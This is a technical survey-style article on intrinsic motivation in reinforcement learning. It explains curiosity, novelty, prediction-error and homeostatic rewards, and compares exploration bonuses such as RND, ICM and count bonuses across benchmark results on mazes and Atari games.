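# Intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning: curiosity, prediction error and homeostatic drives as rewards

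## What counts as an intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Usually the reward measures success at a task, such as points in a game or a robot's distance from its target. With intrinsic motivation, the program calculates some or all of its reward from its own experience. It may reward itself for meeting something unfamiliar, getting better at prediction, or keeping its battery near a set level. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first suggested such a reward, as an artificial analogue of curiosity.

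### Agents, returns and exploration

Textbooks call the learner an agent and everything it deals with the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and a reward follows. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Learning means changing the policy so that more reward comes in over time, and "over time" needs a definition. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time $t$ as

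$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

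The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. It lets a reward influence behaviour long before the reward arrives, because a corridor with no reward in it still acquires a high value if it leads to a prize. Intrinsic rewards have the same effect. If the agent is rewarded for surprise and surprises tend to occur in a certain room, the way to that room also becomes valuable, and the agent will seek the room out.

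An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never find out that its estimates are wrong. The standard illustration is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose the agent has played the left machine ten times and won six, and has played the right machine once and lost. Playing left exploits what the agent knows, while playing right explores, which probably means a lower payout now but may reveal a better machine. Murphy points out that an agent could solve this problem optimally if it tracked its beliefs about every machine and planned over how those beliefs would change. That calculation is infeasible for most problems of any size, so practitioners use cruder methods, such as taking a random action some small fraction of the time. Another approach is to add an intrinsic reward for exploring and leave the ordinary learning algorithm unchanged.

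### Where the reward comes from, and what it depends on

An extrinsic reward, or task reward, is one that the designer or the environment sets for doing the task. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own observations, models or internal state, whatever the task happens to be. The agent can learn from either alone. The commonest way to use both is to add them:

$$r = r_e + \beta r_i$$

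Here $r_e$ is the task reward, $r_i$ the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ a weight the designer picks. An intrinsic reward used this way is a bonus. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, put a weight on each term and use $\beta$ for the extrinsic one, which can confuse readers who move between papers. One weight is enough, since multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best.

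Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards cannot be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the agent, as *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) explains. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts the "critic" that produces rewards in the environment. This is badly misleading for an animal, because food is outside the animal but the reward signal it triggers comes from the animal's own brain, for example from its dopamine system. A better diagram splits the environment into external and internal parts and puts the critic in the internal part. Every reward is then internal. The same holds for software, where some line of code has to compute the reward whether it represents a game score or surprise.

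In most cases, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in whether they depend on the agent's past experience. Aubret and colleagues treat an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment that does not depend on what the agent has experienced there before. If an agent opens the same door twice under the same conditions, a task reward for opening doors is the same both times, but a novelty reward is smaller the second time because the agent has opened that door before.

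Hunger is a hard case for this test. The reward an animal gets from food depends on its state, specifically how much it has already eaten, yet most people would call food the standard example of an extrinsic reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto admit that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is hard to make precise, and their experiments show why.

The researchers put a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. They scored its fitness as the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each a small table with one number for every combination of hungry and thirsty, and let creatures learn under each for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Under the best table, a hungry creature lost 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and 0.01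 if it was not. Every table that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because some tables rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that the creatures drank plenty and ate too seldom.

In a second experiment, the food was in boxes that the creature had to open, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function penalized half-open boxes slightly less than other states. Creatures with that reward function opened boxes even while they were empty, so they were already doing so when food appeared.

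The paper calls the water reward extrinsic and the box reward intrinsic. Both are entries in the same sort of table, and the learning algorithm handles them identically. In their follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference is a matter of degree: the more directly a behaviour serves evolutionary success, the more extrinsic its reward. For an engineered agent, the designer's purpose takes the place of evolutionary success. They also deny that dependence on internal state defines an intrinsic reward, although typical examples have it. The definition given above, which does count internal state, is therefore a convention. It is useful for building agents because it identifies the inputs the reward needs, but it classes hunger and battery charge as intrinsic, which these researchers might not.

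The follow-up also shows that agents rewarded with the weighted sum can do better at the task than agents given only the task reward. An agent searches a grid for worms, which it can detect only when standing on the same square. Its task reward is 1 when it has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic term is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state, so repeating a recent move earns little. The researchers searched for the best pair of weights and measured the food that agents collected in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 environments. The best pair put about 6.7 times as much weight on the intrinsic term as on eating.

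| Reward | Mean fitness |
| --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| Eating plus the intrinsic term, best weights | 408.7 |

Random wandering did over fifty times better than learning from the task reward, because the learner got badly stuck. Its planner treated the current observation as the whole state of the world, so it kept predicting food where it had found food before. The intrinsic term made the agent move on despite those predictions. The result is therefore strong evidence for agents with this limitation, but it can't be used to estimate with much confidence how much a bonus would help an agent with a better planner.

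### What the signals pay for

Dozens of intrinsic rewards exist, and it is more useful for a builder to sort them by what they reward than by formula. Sorted this way, they fall into five families.

| Family | What raises the reward | What the agent has to maintain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | An outcome far from what the agent predicted | A forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action |
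| Novelty | An observation or action that is rare in the agent's history | Counts, or some memory of the past |
| Learning | A model that improves, or beliefs that change | The model or beliefs before and after the experience |
| Stability | Internal variables near their targets, or predictable surroundings | Target values, or a model to judge predictability |
| Control | Actions that make a difference to what the agent observes later | An estimate of what its actions can bring about |

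The families of intrinsic reward overlap early in training, when everything is new, poorly predicted and worth learning from, but they diverge later. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep getting reward from pure randomness, such as a flickering screen. Researchers call this failure the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for learning progress has no reason to keep watching the screen once its model stops improving, and an agent rewarded for stability avoids it in favor of predictable surroundings.

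Other authors divide the field differently. Aubret and colleagues group the work under surprise, novelty and skill learning. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan divide signals mainly into knowledge-based ones, which concern how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based ones, which concern what the agent can do.

### What came from psychology and what did not

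The term comes from psychology, where it arose in opposition to Clark Hull's drive theory. In the middle of the twentieth century, Hull's theory held that all behaviour traces back to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, directly or through learned association. Some animal behaviour contradicted this. Singh and colleagues, in their follow-up paper, recall that hungry rats will sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, and will cross electrified grids to do so, and that monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that exploration appears too soon after birth to be a by-product of hunger or fear. Reinforcement learning adopted the idea that information can be rewarding in itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, build their definition on Berlyne's theory. Aubret and colleagues use a similar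 definition, in which comparing information from different sources makes an activity intrinsically motivating, regardless of what the information means.

Reinforcement learning researchers also count rewards based on homeostatic drives as intrinsic, even though psychologists had set curiosity against Hull's drive theory. A homeostatic drive is the distance of an internal variable from its target, which is a simple computational version of Hull's idea.

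Intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning leave out much of the psychological concept. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions, and they ground it in needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. Rewards for skill or control correspond roughly to competence, but nothing in the families above corresponds to relatedness or to autonomy, a person's sense of having chosen the activity.

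The sum $r_e + \beta r_i$ also omits the effect of external rewards on intrinsic motivation. This omission matters more than the first for anyone who reasons by analogy from people to agents. Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by telling participants that the task is over, leaving them alone with it and some distractions, and timing how long they go back to it. Ryan and Deci report that, on this kind of evidence, virtually every sort of expected, tangible reward for performance reduces people's intrinsic motivation. In the sum, a larger $r_e$ leaves $r_i$ unchanged for the same experience. The two rewards still compete for the agent's time, but the designer can change the balance between them by adjusting $\beta$.

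### Two kinds of uncertainty

Several of the families depend on the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. More data would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$. An agent that knows nothing about the coin treats every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Murphy gives an updating rule for slot machines that either pay or do not, and the same rule applies here. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ follow a Beta$(1+h,\,1+t)$ distribution, and its predicted probability of heads is $(1+h)/(2+h+t)$. An agent that has seen no tosses and one that has seen 500 heads and 500 tails therefore both predict heads with probability one half, but only the second is confident that the coin is close to fair.

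Information theory puts numbers on this. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave it, so an outcome with probability ½ carries 1 bit and one with probability ¼ carries 2. The average surprisal is the entropy, $H$. For the next toss $X$,

$$\underbrace{H(X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(X \mid \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(X;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

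where $H(X \mid \theta)$ is the entropy that would remain, on average, if somebody told the agent the bias, and $I(X;\theta)$ is how much the toss can teach about it. The total is 1 bit for both agents. For the newcomer it splits into about 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. For the agent with a thousand tosses behind it, the epistemic part is below 0.001 bits. A reward that measures only how surprised the agent is cannot tell these two situations apart, even though another toss is worth watching in the first and almost worthless in the second.

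### Three rooms

We can compute what each signal does in a small invented world, where an agent starts in a hallway with three rooms off it.

The lamp room has a lamp and four buttons. A fixed rule, unknown to the agent, assigns each button one of four lamp colours. Each button's colour was chosen independently, with all four equally likely, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible rules. The agent therefore has 8 bits to learn, and all of its uncertainty is epistemic. The first time the agent presses a button, the lamp's colour has a surprisal of 2 bits. If the agent remembers the result, the surprisal is 0 bits on later presses of that button.

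In the screen room, a separate fair coin flip sets each of ten pixels to black or white at every step, whatever the agent does. All 1,024 patterns are equally likely, so each new picture carries 10 bits of surprisal, however many the agent has already seen. The agent might at first be unsure whether the pixels are fair, and enough pictures would settle that, but each step would still carry 10 bits of surprisal, all of it aleatoric.

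The third room is empty, so the agent gets the same blank observation at every step and has nothing to learn or be surprised by.

The task doesn't involve any of the rooms. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a point ten steps down the hallway, and the episode then ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking straight there is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ at the start. Stopping to press each button once would add four steps, not counting the walk in and out of the rooms, and lower that value to about 0.87. The agent therefore does best to ignore the rooms once it knows where the reward is. Until it first reaches the reward, however, its task reward is zero at every step, so it has nothing from which to learn the way.

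## When a task reward is enough and when it is not

A task reward can sometimes be enough even if it is zero until the first success. In the hallway without the rooms, an agent that steps forward or back at random reaches the prize after 110 steps on average. From then on it has a reward to learn from, and an intrinsic reward would add little. Random search works there because a wrong move sets the agent back only one step.

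### The odds of finding a reward by chance

Suppose instead that a task takes 20 steps, that each step offers two actions of which one is right, and that a single wrong action ends the attempt. An agent choosing at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million per attempt. After a million attempts it still has a 39% chance of never having succeeded. Each further step doubles the expected wait, so a 30-step task takes about a billion attempts. A hallway of 20 steps, by contrast, takes a random walker 420 steps. What makes a reward hard to find is how much progress a mistake destroys, more than how far away the reward is.

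ε-greedy exploration, which adds occasional random actions to an otherwise greedy policy, cannot improve these odds, because the agent's value estimates contain no information about the task before the first reward.

A bonus can guide the agent to the reward. Suppose the bonus rewards the agent whenever it gets further than ever before, and the agent learns from each attempt at once. It then repeats the part it knows and tries something new. Each failure rules out one wrong action, so the agent fails at most 20 times and succeeds by the 21st attempt. Real agents learn far more slowly, but the number of attempts still grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of doubling with each step. This depends on new observations lying on the way to the reward, which is true of this task by design but false of many others.

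The standard example of a sparse reward is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player earns the first points only after climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole and then to a platform, climbing down another ladder, jumping over an enemy, climbing a third ladder and taking a key. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, scored 0 after 200 million frames of play with ε-greedy exploration.

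### The nine-room maze

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows that a bonus can help an agent learn a task when the task reward alone is not enough. The experiment used a 3D maze of nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It saw only images and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and everything else gave 0.

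The researchers trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, under the task reward alone and under the task reward plus a bonus for prediction error. With the task reward alone, no agent found the goal in any trial. With the bonus, agents typically learned to reach it every time. This held for two ways of encoding the images before predicting them, so the result is less likely to depend on a particular encoding. However, the experiment used only one maze, and adding a television to it drastically slowed the agents with the bonus.

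The same researchers also tried the bonus on five Atari games with sparse rewards, in a side experiment with three runs per setting and without tuning the bonus's weight. They report an improvement in four games, but the gains are weak evidence that the bonus helps. In *Venture*, the mean score rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as would happen if only one of the three runs scored any points. In *Private Eye*, the mean fell from 5,020 to 3,037.

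### The same bonuses with a stronger learner

New bonuses usually came with new learning algorithms and longer training, so it was hard to tell which had raised the scores. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) separated these effects by training every agent with the same algorithm, Rainbow (a stronger descendant of DQN), for 200 million frames. The researchers tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then ran it on other games with the same settings. The full version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended the comparison to 60 games.

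The table gives final scores from the full version for three of the four bonuses. The count bonus rewards images that a statistical model rates as rarely seen. Random network distillation (RND) rewards images on which one network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed network. The curiosity module (ICM) rewards errors in predicting the results of actions. Noisy networks, in the last column, add learned random noise to the agent's weights instead of adding a bonus to the reward.

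| Game | ε-greedy | Count bonus | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sparse rewards* | | | | | |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
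| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| *Easy exploration* | | | | | |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 18,773 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 5,434 | 6,416 | 6,499 | 6,016 |

The bonuses clearly improve the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, though RND does no better than the older count bonus. They don't meaningfully improve scores on the other six sparse games, and all of them score far below ε-greedy on *Gravitar*. The count bonus also lowers the score on three of the four easy games. Over all 60 games, RND scores higher than ε-greedy in 25 and lower in 34, though many of the differences are too small to be meaningful.

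Neither tuning nor training time explains this result. Tuning the bonuses on a single hard game could have made them too strong for the rest, but the overall results were similar when the researchers retuned the count bonus and RND on five other games. Among the sparse games, training for a billion frames helped only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, the table understates what the complete RND method can do, because the agent used only the bonus, without other techniques that RND's inventors had found critical.

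### How both results can hold

Without a bonus, PPO never reached the goal of the maze, whereas Rainbow with ε-greedy found rewards in nearly every Atari game that researchers had labelled hard. Once an agent has found some rewards, a bonus helps much less.

The label came from experiments with DQN and was out of date. A game that is too hard for one learner may be manageable for another. On *Venture* without any bonus, for example, PPO averaged 0 after 100 million frames in the experiments of Burda and colleagues, while Rainbow averaged 1,541 after the same number of frames. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that adding a count bonus to an improved DQN brought dramatic progress on the same game.

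Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's prioritized replay may be the reason. Rainbow stores past experience and learns more often from the transitions it predicted badly, so it can learn many times from a reward it found once by chance, without a bonus to bring it back there. They did not test this explanation by removing the replay. Prioritized replay also cannot help an agent that has never seen a reward, which is why the maze result still holds.

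No agent in the table scored above zero on *Pitfall!*, with or without a bonus. A bonus is worth considering when the task reward fails, but it may fail too.

### What the task reward teaches

What a task reward is given for matters more than how often it arrives. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this on agents that must remember what they have seen. They combined two bonuses with five kinds of memory network and a control without memory, and ran each combination ten times. Both bonuses are episodic, meaning they reward novelty within one attempt and reset for the next. E3B gives a graded bonus at every step, while NovelD gives one only on the first visit to an observation.

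In one task the agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays where it was, so an agent that remembers its falls can work out the route. The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only the reward. These are the success rates, averaged over the five networks with memory:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
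| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The same, plus 0.1 per step of progress along the path | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus a tiny amount for re-entering known squares | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Rewarding progress helped more than adding either bonus to the sparse reward, and adding E3B to the progress reward made results worse. Rewarding something irrelevant hurt performance, even though the reward arrived just as often. The last row, with a penalty for stepping off the path, is the most alarming for a designer. The best policy never steps off the path, so it never incurs the penalty and remains the best policy. Yet without a bonus, every agent learned to stay on squares it had found to be safe until time ran out, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. With a bonus, agents reached it within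 the first ten thousand steps. NovelD's bonus added only about 0.3 times as much reward per step as the penalty removed, so it did not work simply by outweighing the penalty.

The networks differ much more than the averages suggest. With the sparse reward, E3B raised one network's score from 0.17 to 0.63 and another's only from 0.14 to 0.18, while the control without memory fell from 0.06 to almost zero. A bonus leads an agent to new places, but the agent also has to remember what it finds there. The experiments cover one learning algorithm and small artificial worlds, so these scores should not be assumed to hold for other systems, though the order of the rows is more likely to generalize.

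The researchers prove that a bonus is redundant in a second task. The agent watches a sequence of $k$ symbols and must then reproduce it in reverse. One error ends the attempt, and the agent sees the same blank observation at every step while reproducing the sequence. Let $\tau$ be the number of symbols it gets right. The proof has three steps.

1. For a given sequence, what the agent observes depends on its actions only through $\tau$. A run with a higher $\tau$ shows everything that a run with a lower $\tau$ shows, and then continues.
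2. A bonus that is never negative and depends only on the observations so far can therefore only grow, or stay level, as $\tau$ increases.
3. The task return strictly increases with $\tau$. This always holds if each correct symbol pays at once. If the whole payment comes at the end, it holds when $\gamma > (k-1)/k$, because otherwise discounting would make it better to stop early.

A policy that reproduces every symbol thus maximizes both parts of the reward, whatever the weight $\beta$, so the best policies are the same with or without the bonus. The theorem covers E3B exactly and NovelD up to one small term. It doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds the best policies, but the experiments are consistent with it, since neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 0.08. In practice, exploration serves no purpose when the agent can affect what it sees only by ending the attempt.

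### Alternatives to a bonus

A denser task reward is the first alternative to consider, and the invisible path shows that it can help but is also risky. It worked when it rewarded what the agent had to learn. The researchers could write such a reward because their program contained the path's location. Someone training a robot to tidy a room may have no such measure of progress, and Burda and colleagues call designing dense rewards a challenging engineering problem.

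Demonstrations also improve the odds of reaching the reward. Suppose a person has recorded one success at the 20-step task. The trainer can start the agent one step before the end, where a random action succeeds half the time, and move the starting point back a step each time the agent masters the remaining steps. The agent then never faces more than one unfamiliar choice at each stage. This method requires someone who can do the task, and the agent may never find a better route than the one it was shown.

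Returning to saved states requires no expert, but it does require a simulator, because a physical robot has no saved states to return to. If the simulator can store the furthest point reached and restart from there, a wrong action wastes only one try, and random choice gets through the 20 steps in 40 tries on average, without any learning. The result is a single sequence of actions, which the agent must still turn into a policy if chance events can disrupt it. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite 400,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* for Go-Explore, which uses such returns, against roughly 5,000 for their best bonuses. Training conditions differed too much for the ratio to mean much, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

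An agent can also explore better without a change to its reward. Noisy networks gave the most consistent improvements across the 60 games, despite a middling result on *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains several value estimates, each with a fixed random network added to it, and finds that these additions can be critical to exploring the same game. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses an outside model to judge when to explore, based on the task description and the agent's history. The model can also score experiences for novelty, but those scores are a bonus added to the reward, and the paper notes that their usefulness depends on their content and scale.

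### Deciding

To decide whether the task reward is enough, a builder should first run the agent on that reward alone, using the strongest learner available, and count how many attempts earn any reward. If $N$ independent attempts by a random policy earn nothing, the chance of success per attempt is probably below $3/N$ (with 95% confidence). A builder who can run a million attempts and sees no success in the first hundred thousand should therefore expect at most about 30 successes from random behaviour, and perhaps none.

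If most runs find rewards, the benefits of an intrinsic bonus are unlikely to outweigh its risks, and improving the learner is more likely to help. If the runs find none, it makes sense to check the task reward before adding to it. A small penalty for exploratory moves may have taught the agent to stay still. In that case, episodes run to the time limit with no penalties and no successes, and the simplest fix to try is removing the penalty. The next options, where the task allows them, are rewarding real progress, restarting from saved states and using demonstrations.

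A bonus is the right choice when none of these is available and three further conditions hold. The agent's actions must affect what it observes, or there is nothing to explore. The agent must be able to remember and use what it finds. Whatever the bonus rewards must lead towards the task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that can either inspect an alarm or keep a random display running. Inspection is informative, but a count bonus gives more reward in the long run for keeping the display running, because the display keeps producing a wider range of observations.

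Even then, the comparison should include an agent without the bonus, with the same learner and the same amount of training. It should also cover more than one task, because every bonus in the table would have looked like a success if tested only on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

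## Rewarding prediction error

The bonus that led PPO to the goal of the nine-room maze was prediction error, the oldest curiosity signal in reinforcement learning. The agent trains a forward model alongside its policy, and each step of training goes like this:

1. The agent receives an observation $x_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$.
2. The forward model $f$ predicts the next observation, $f(x_t, a_t)$.
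3. The environment returns the actual next observation, $x_{t+1}$.
4. The agent's intrinsic reward is the distance between the two, $\|f(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1}\|$.
5. The forward model learns from the step, which lowers its error on similar steps, and the policy learns from the reward.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors. Curiosity is the agent's attraction to situations its model predicts poorly. As the agent revisits such a situation, the model's predictions usually improve, so the reward fades and the agent becomes bored and moves on.

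Schmidhuber's first implementation was more roundabout than the five steps, according to his follow-up paper of the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. An extra output of the model learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller (his word for the policy) learned to choose actions that made this output high. Since the predicted error came from a neural network, backpropagation could compute how to change the controller to raise it. Most later work gives the error directly to an ordinary learning algorithm as a reward.

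The controller network maximizes the prediction error that the model network minimizes. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) compares this to the competition between the two networks in a generative adversarial network. The competition helps exploration only while the model can still reduce its error. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber calls it optimistic to assume that a model with a high error will improve. The assumption fails when what the model has to predict is random or too complicated for it to learn.

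### Surprisal and squared error

A forward model can also output a probability for every possible next observation instead of a single guess. The natural reward is then the surprisal of what happened, $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$. Burda and colleagues define their curiosity reward this way and then use squared error in the experiments, which amounts to the same thing under one assumption. Suppose the model's guess is the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions:

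$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x_t,a_t) - x_{t+1}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|f(x_t,a_t) - x_{t+1}\|^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term and the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ are the same for every step, so squared error ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal. The factor only rescales the reward, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

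With a fixed variance, however, the model cannot represent more uncertainty in some situations than in others, so an error of a given size produces the same reward whether the outcome was easy or impossible to predict. Because the error is squared, doubling it quadruples the reward.

In the lamp room, an agent that remembers what it has seen earns 2 bits for the first press of each button and 0 for later presses. One button's colour carries no information about the others, so the agent can earn at most 8 bits in total, whatever order it presses them in.

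A neural network takes several presses to learn a colour. Suppose it represents the lamp by four numbers, one for each colour, and starts by predicting ¼ for all of them. The squared error on the first press is $(\tfrac34)^2 + 3(\tfrac14)^2 = 0.75$. If each update halves the gap between prediction and truth, the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value with every press, and the total reward from the button is 1. If each update closes only a tenth of the gap, the total is 3.95, almost four times as much from the same room. Changing the forward model's learning rate therefore also changes the reward.

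### Why errors in pixels mislead

A camera image or game screen consists of thousands of numbers, and squared error weights them all equally. In a 42 × 42 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, a nine-pixel key that unexpectedly vanishes adds at most 9 to the squared error. Misjudging the brightness of the whole image by 0.1 adds 17.6, so an agent rewarded for squared error would prefer flickering light to the key.

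Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Predicting the position of every leaf is nearly impossible, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves are irrelevant to anything it does.

Pixel errors can also fail by being too uniform. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, found that a model of raw Atari frames produced nearly the same bonus at most time steps, which gives an agent nothing to follow. They therefore predicted a compressed version of each frame. An autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze an image into a few numbers and redraw it from them, supplied the compression. With $e_t$ as the squared error in predicting the compressed frame, the full reward was

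$$r = r_e + \beta\,\frac{e_t / e_{\max}}{t\,C}$$

Dividing the error by the largest error so far, $e_{\max}$, keeps it between 0 and 1. Dividing the result by the step count $t$ and a constant $C$ makes the bonus shrink over time, whether or not the model has learned anything. For the same relative error, the bonus at step 1,000,000 is a tenth of what it was at step 100,000.

Stadie and colleagues added this bonus to DQN and trained it on 14 Atari games for 5 million steps, with three trials per game. In one version they trained the autoencoder beforehand, on frames from random play. In the other they kept retraining it as the agent played. These are some of the best scores:

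| Game | DQN alone | Bonus, autoencoder trained beforehand | Bonus, autoencoder retrained during play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 68 | 130 | 133 |
| Frostbite | 369 | 649 | 380 |
| Seaquest | 2,106 | 2,636 | 4,472 |
| Q*bert | 4,649 | 3,291 | 3,263 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Bowling*, the agent settled into knocking down six pins per frame when it had no bonus. When the bonus was added, the model soon predicted that outcome well, so the reward for it shrank to almost nothing and the agent tried releasing the ball from other points. In *Q\*bert*, the background changes colour after the first level. The model could not adapt quickly, so nearly every state earned a similar bonus and the agent played worse.

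The paper reports that its bonus gave the fastest learning in 7 of the 14 games, but its table of learning speeds shows 6, even counting the better of the two versions for each game. Part of the gain also came from exploring more, regardless of the method. Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values, scored 605 on *Frostbite* without a bonus.

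### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

An autoencoder has to keep everything needed to reconstruct the image, including leaves. Pathak and colleagues argue that good features should cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and should ignore everything else, including the leaves. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns its features with three networks.

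The encoder $\phi$ turns an observation, a stack of four small greyscale frames, into 288 numbers. The inverse model takes the encodings of two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its loss, $L_I$, is the surprisal of the actual action. The encoder learns from this loss too, so it has to preserve the visible effects of actions.

The forward model $f$ predicts the next encoding from the current one and the action. Its loss, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, is the intrinsic reward:

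$$L_F = \tfrac12\,\|f(\phi(x_t), a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\|^2, \qquad r_i = \eta L_F$$

The three networks train together to minimize $(1-w)L_I + wL_F$, with $w = 0.2$, while the policy trains to maximize the reward. Without the inverse model's loss, $L_I$, the encoder could reduce the forward model's error to zero by mapping every image to the same 288 numbers, and the reward would then be zero everywhere.

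Leaves don't help to predict which way the agent turned, so training doesn't encourage the encoder to represent them, but it often doesn't encourage it to represent the other driver's car either. Burda and colleagues list as a potential weakness of the method that the features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. The agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a maze of nine rooms, for a reward of 1. All the main agents used a learning algorithm called A3C. When the agent started in a room 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned the task, while A3C with ICM learned to succeed every time. A bonus for error in predicting pixels worked about as well as ICM, probably because the agent saw the same textures at the start of every episode. From 350 steps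 away, A3C alone and the pixel bonus both failed completely, but ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three plotted for each method.

Two checks make the result more convincing. The researchers filled 40% of the image with white noise, and ICM still achieved a perfect score from 270 steps away, while the pixel bonus did much worse. They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent found the vest, so a varying reward alone wasn't enough. The noise test was mild, however, because the agent's actions didn't affect the noise. In Burda and colleagues' maze, ICM's features did not stop agents from being distracted by a television they could operate themselves.

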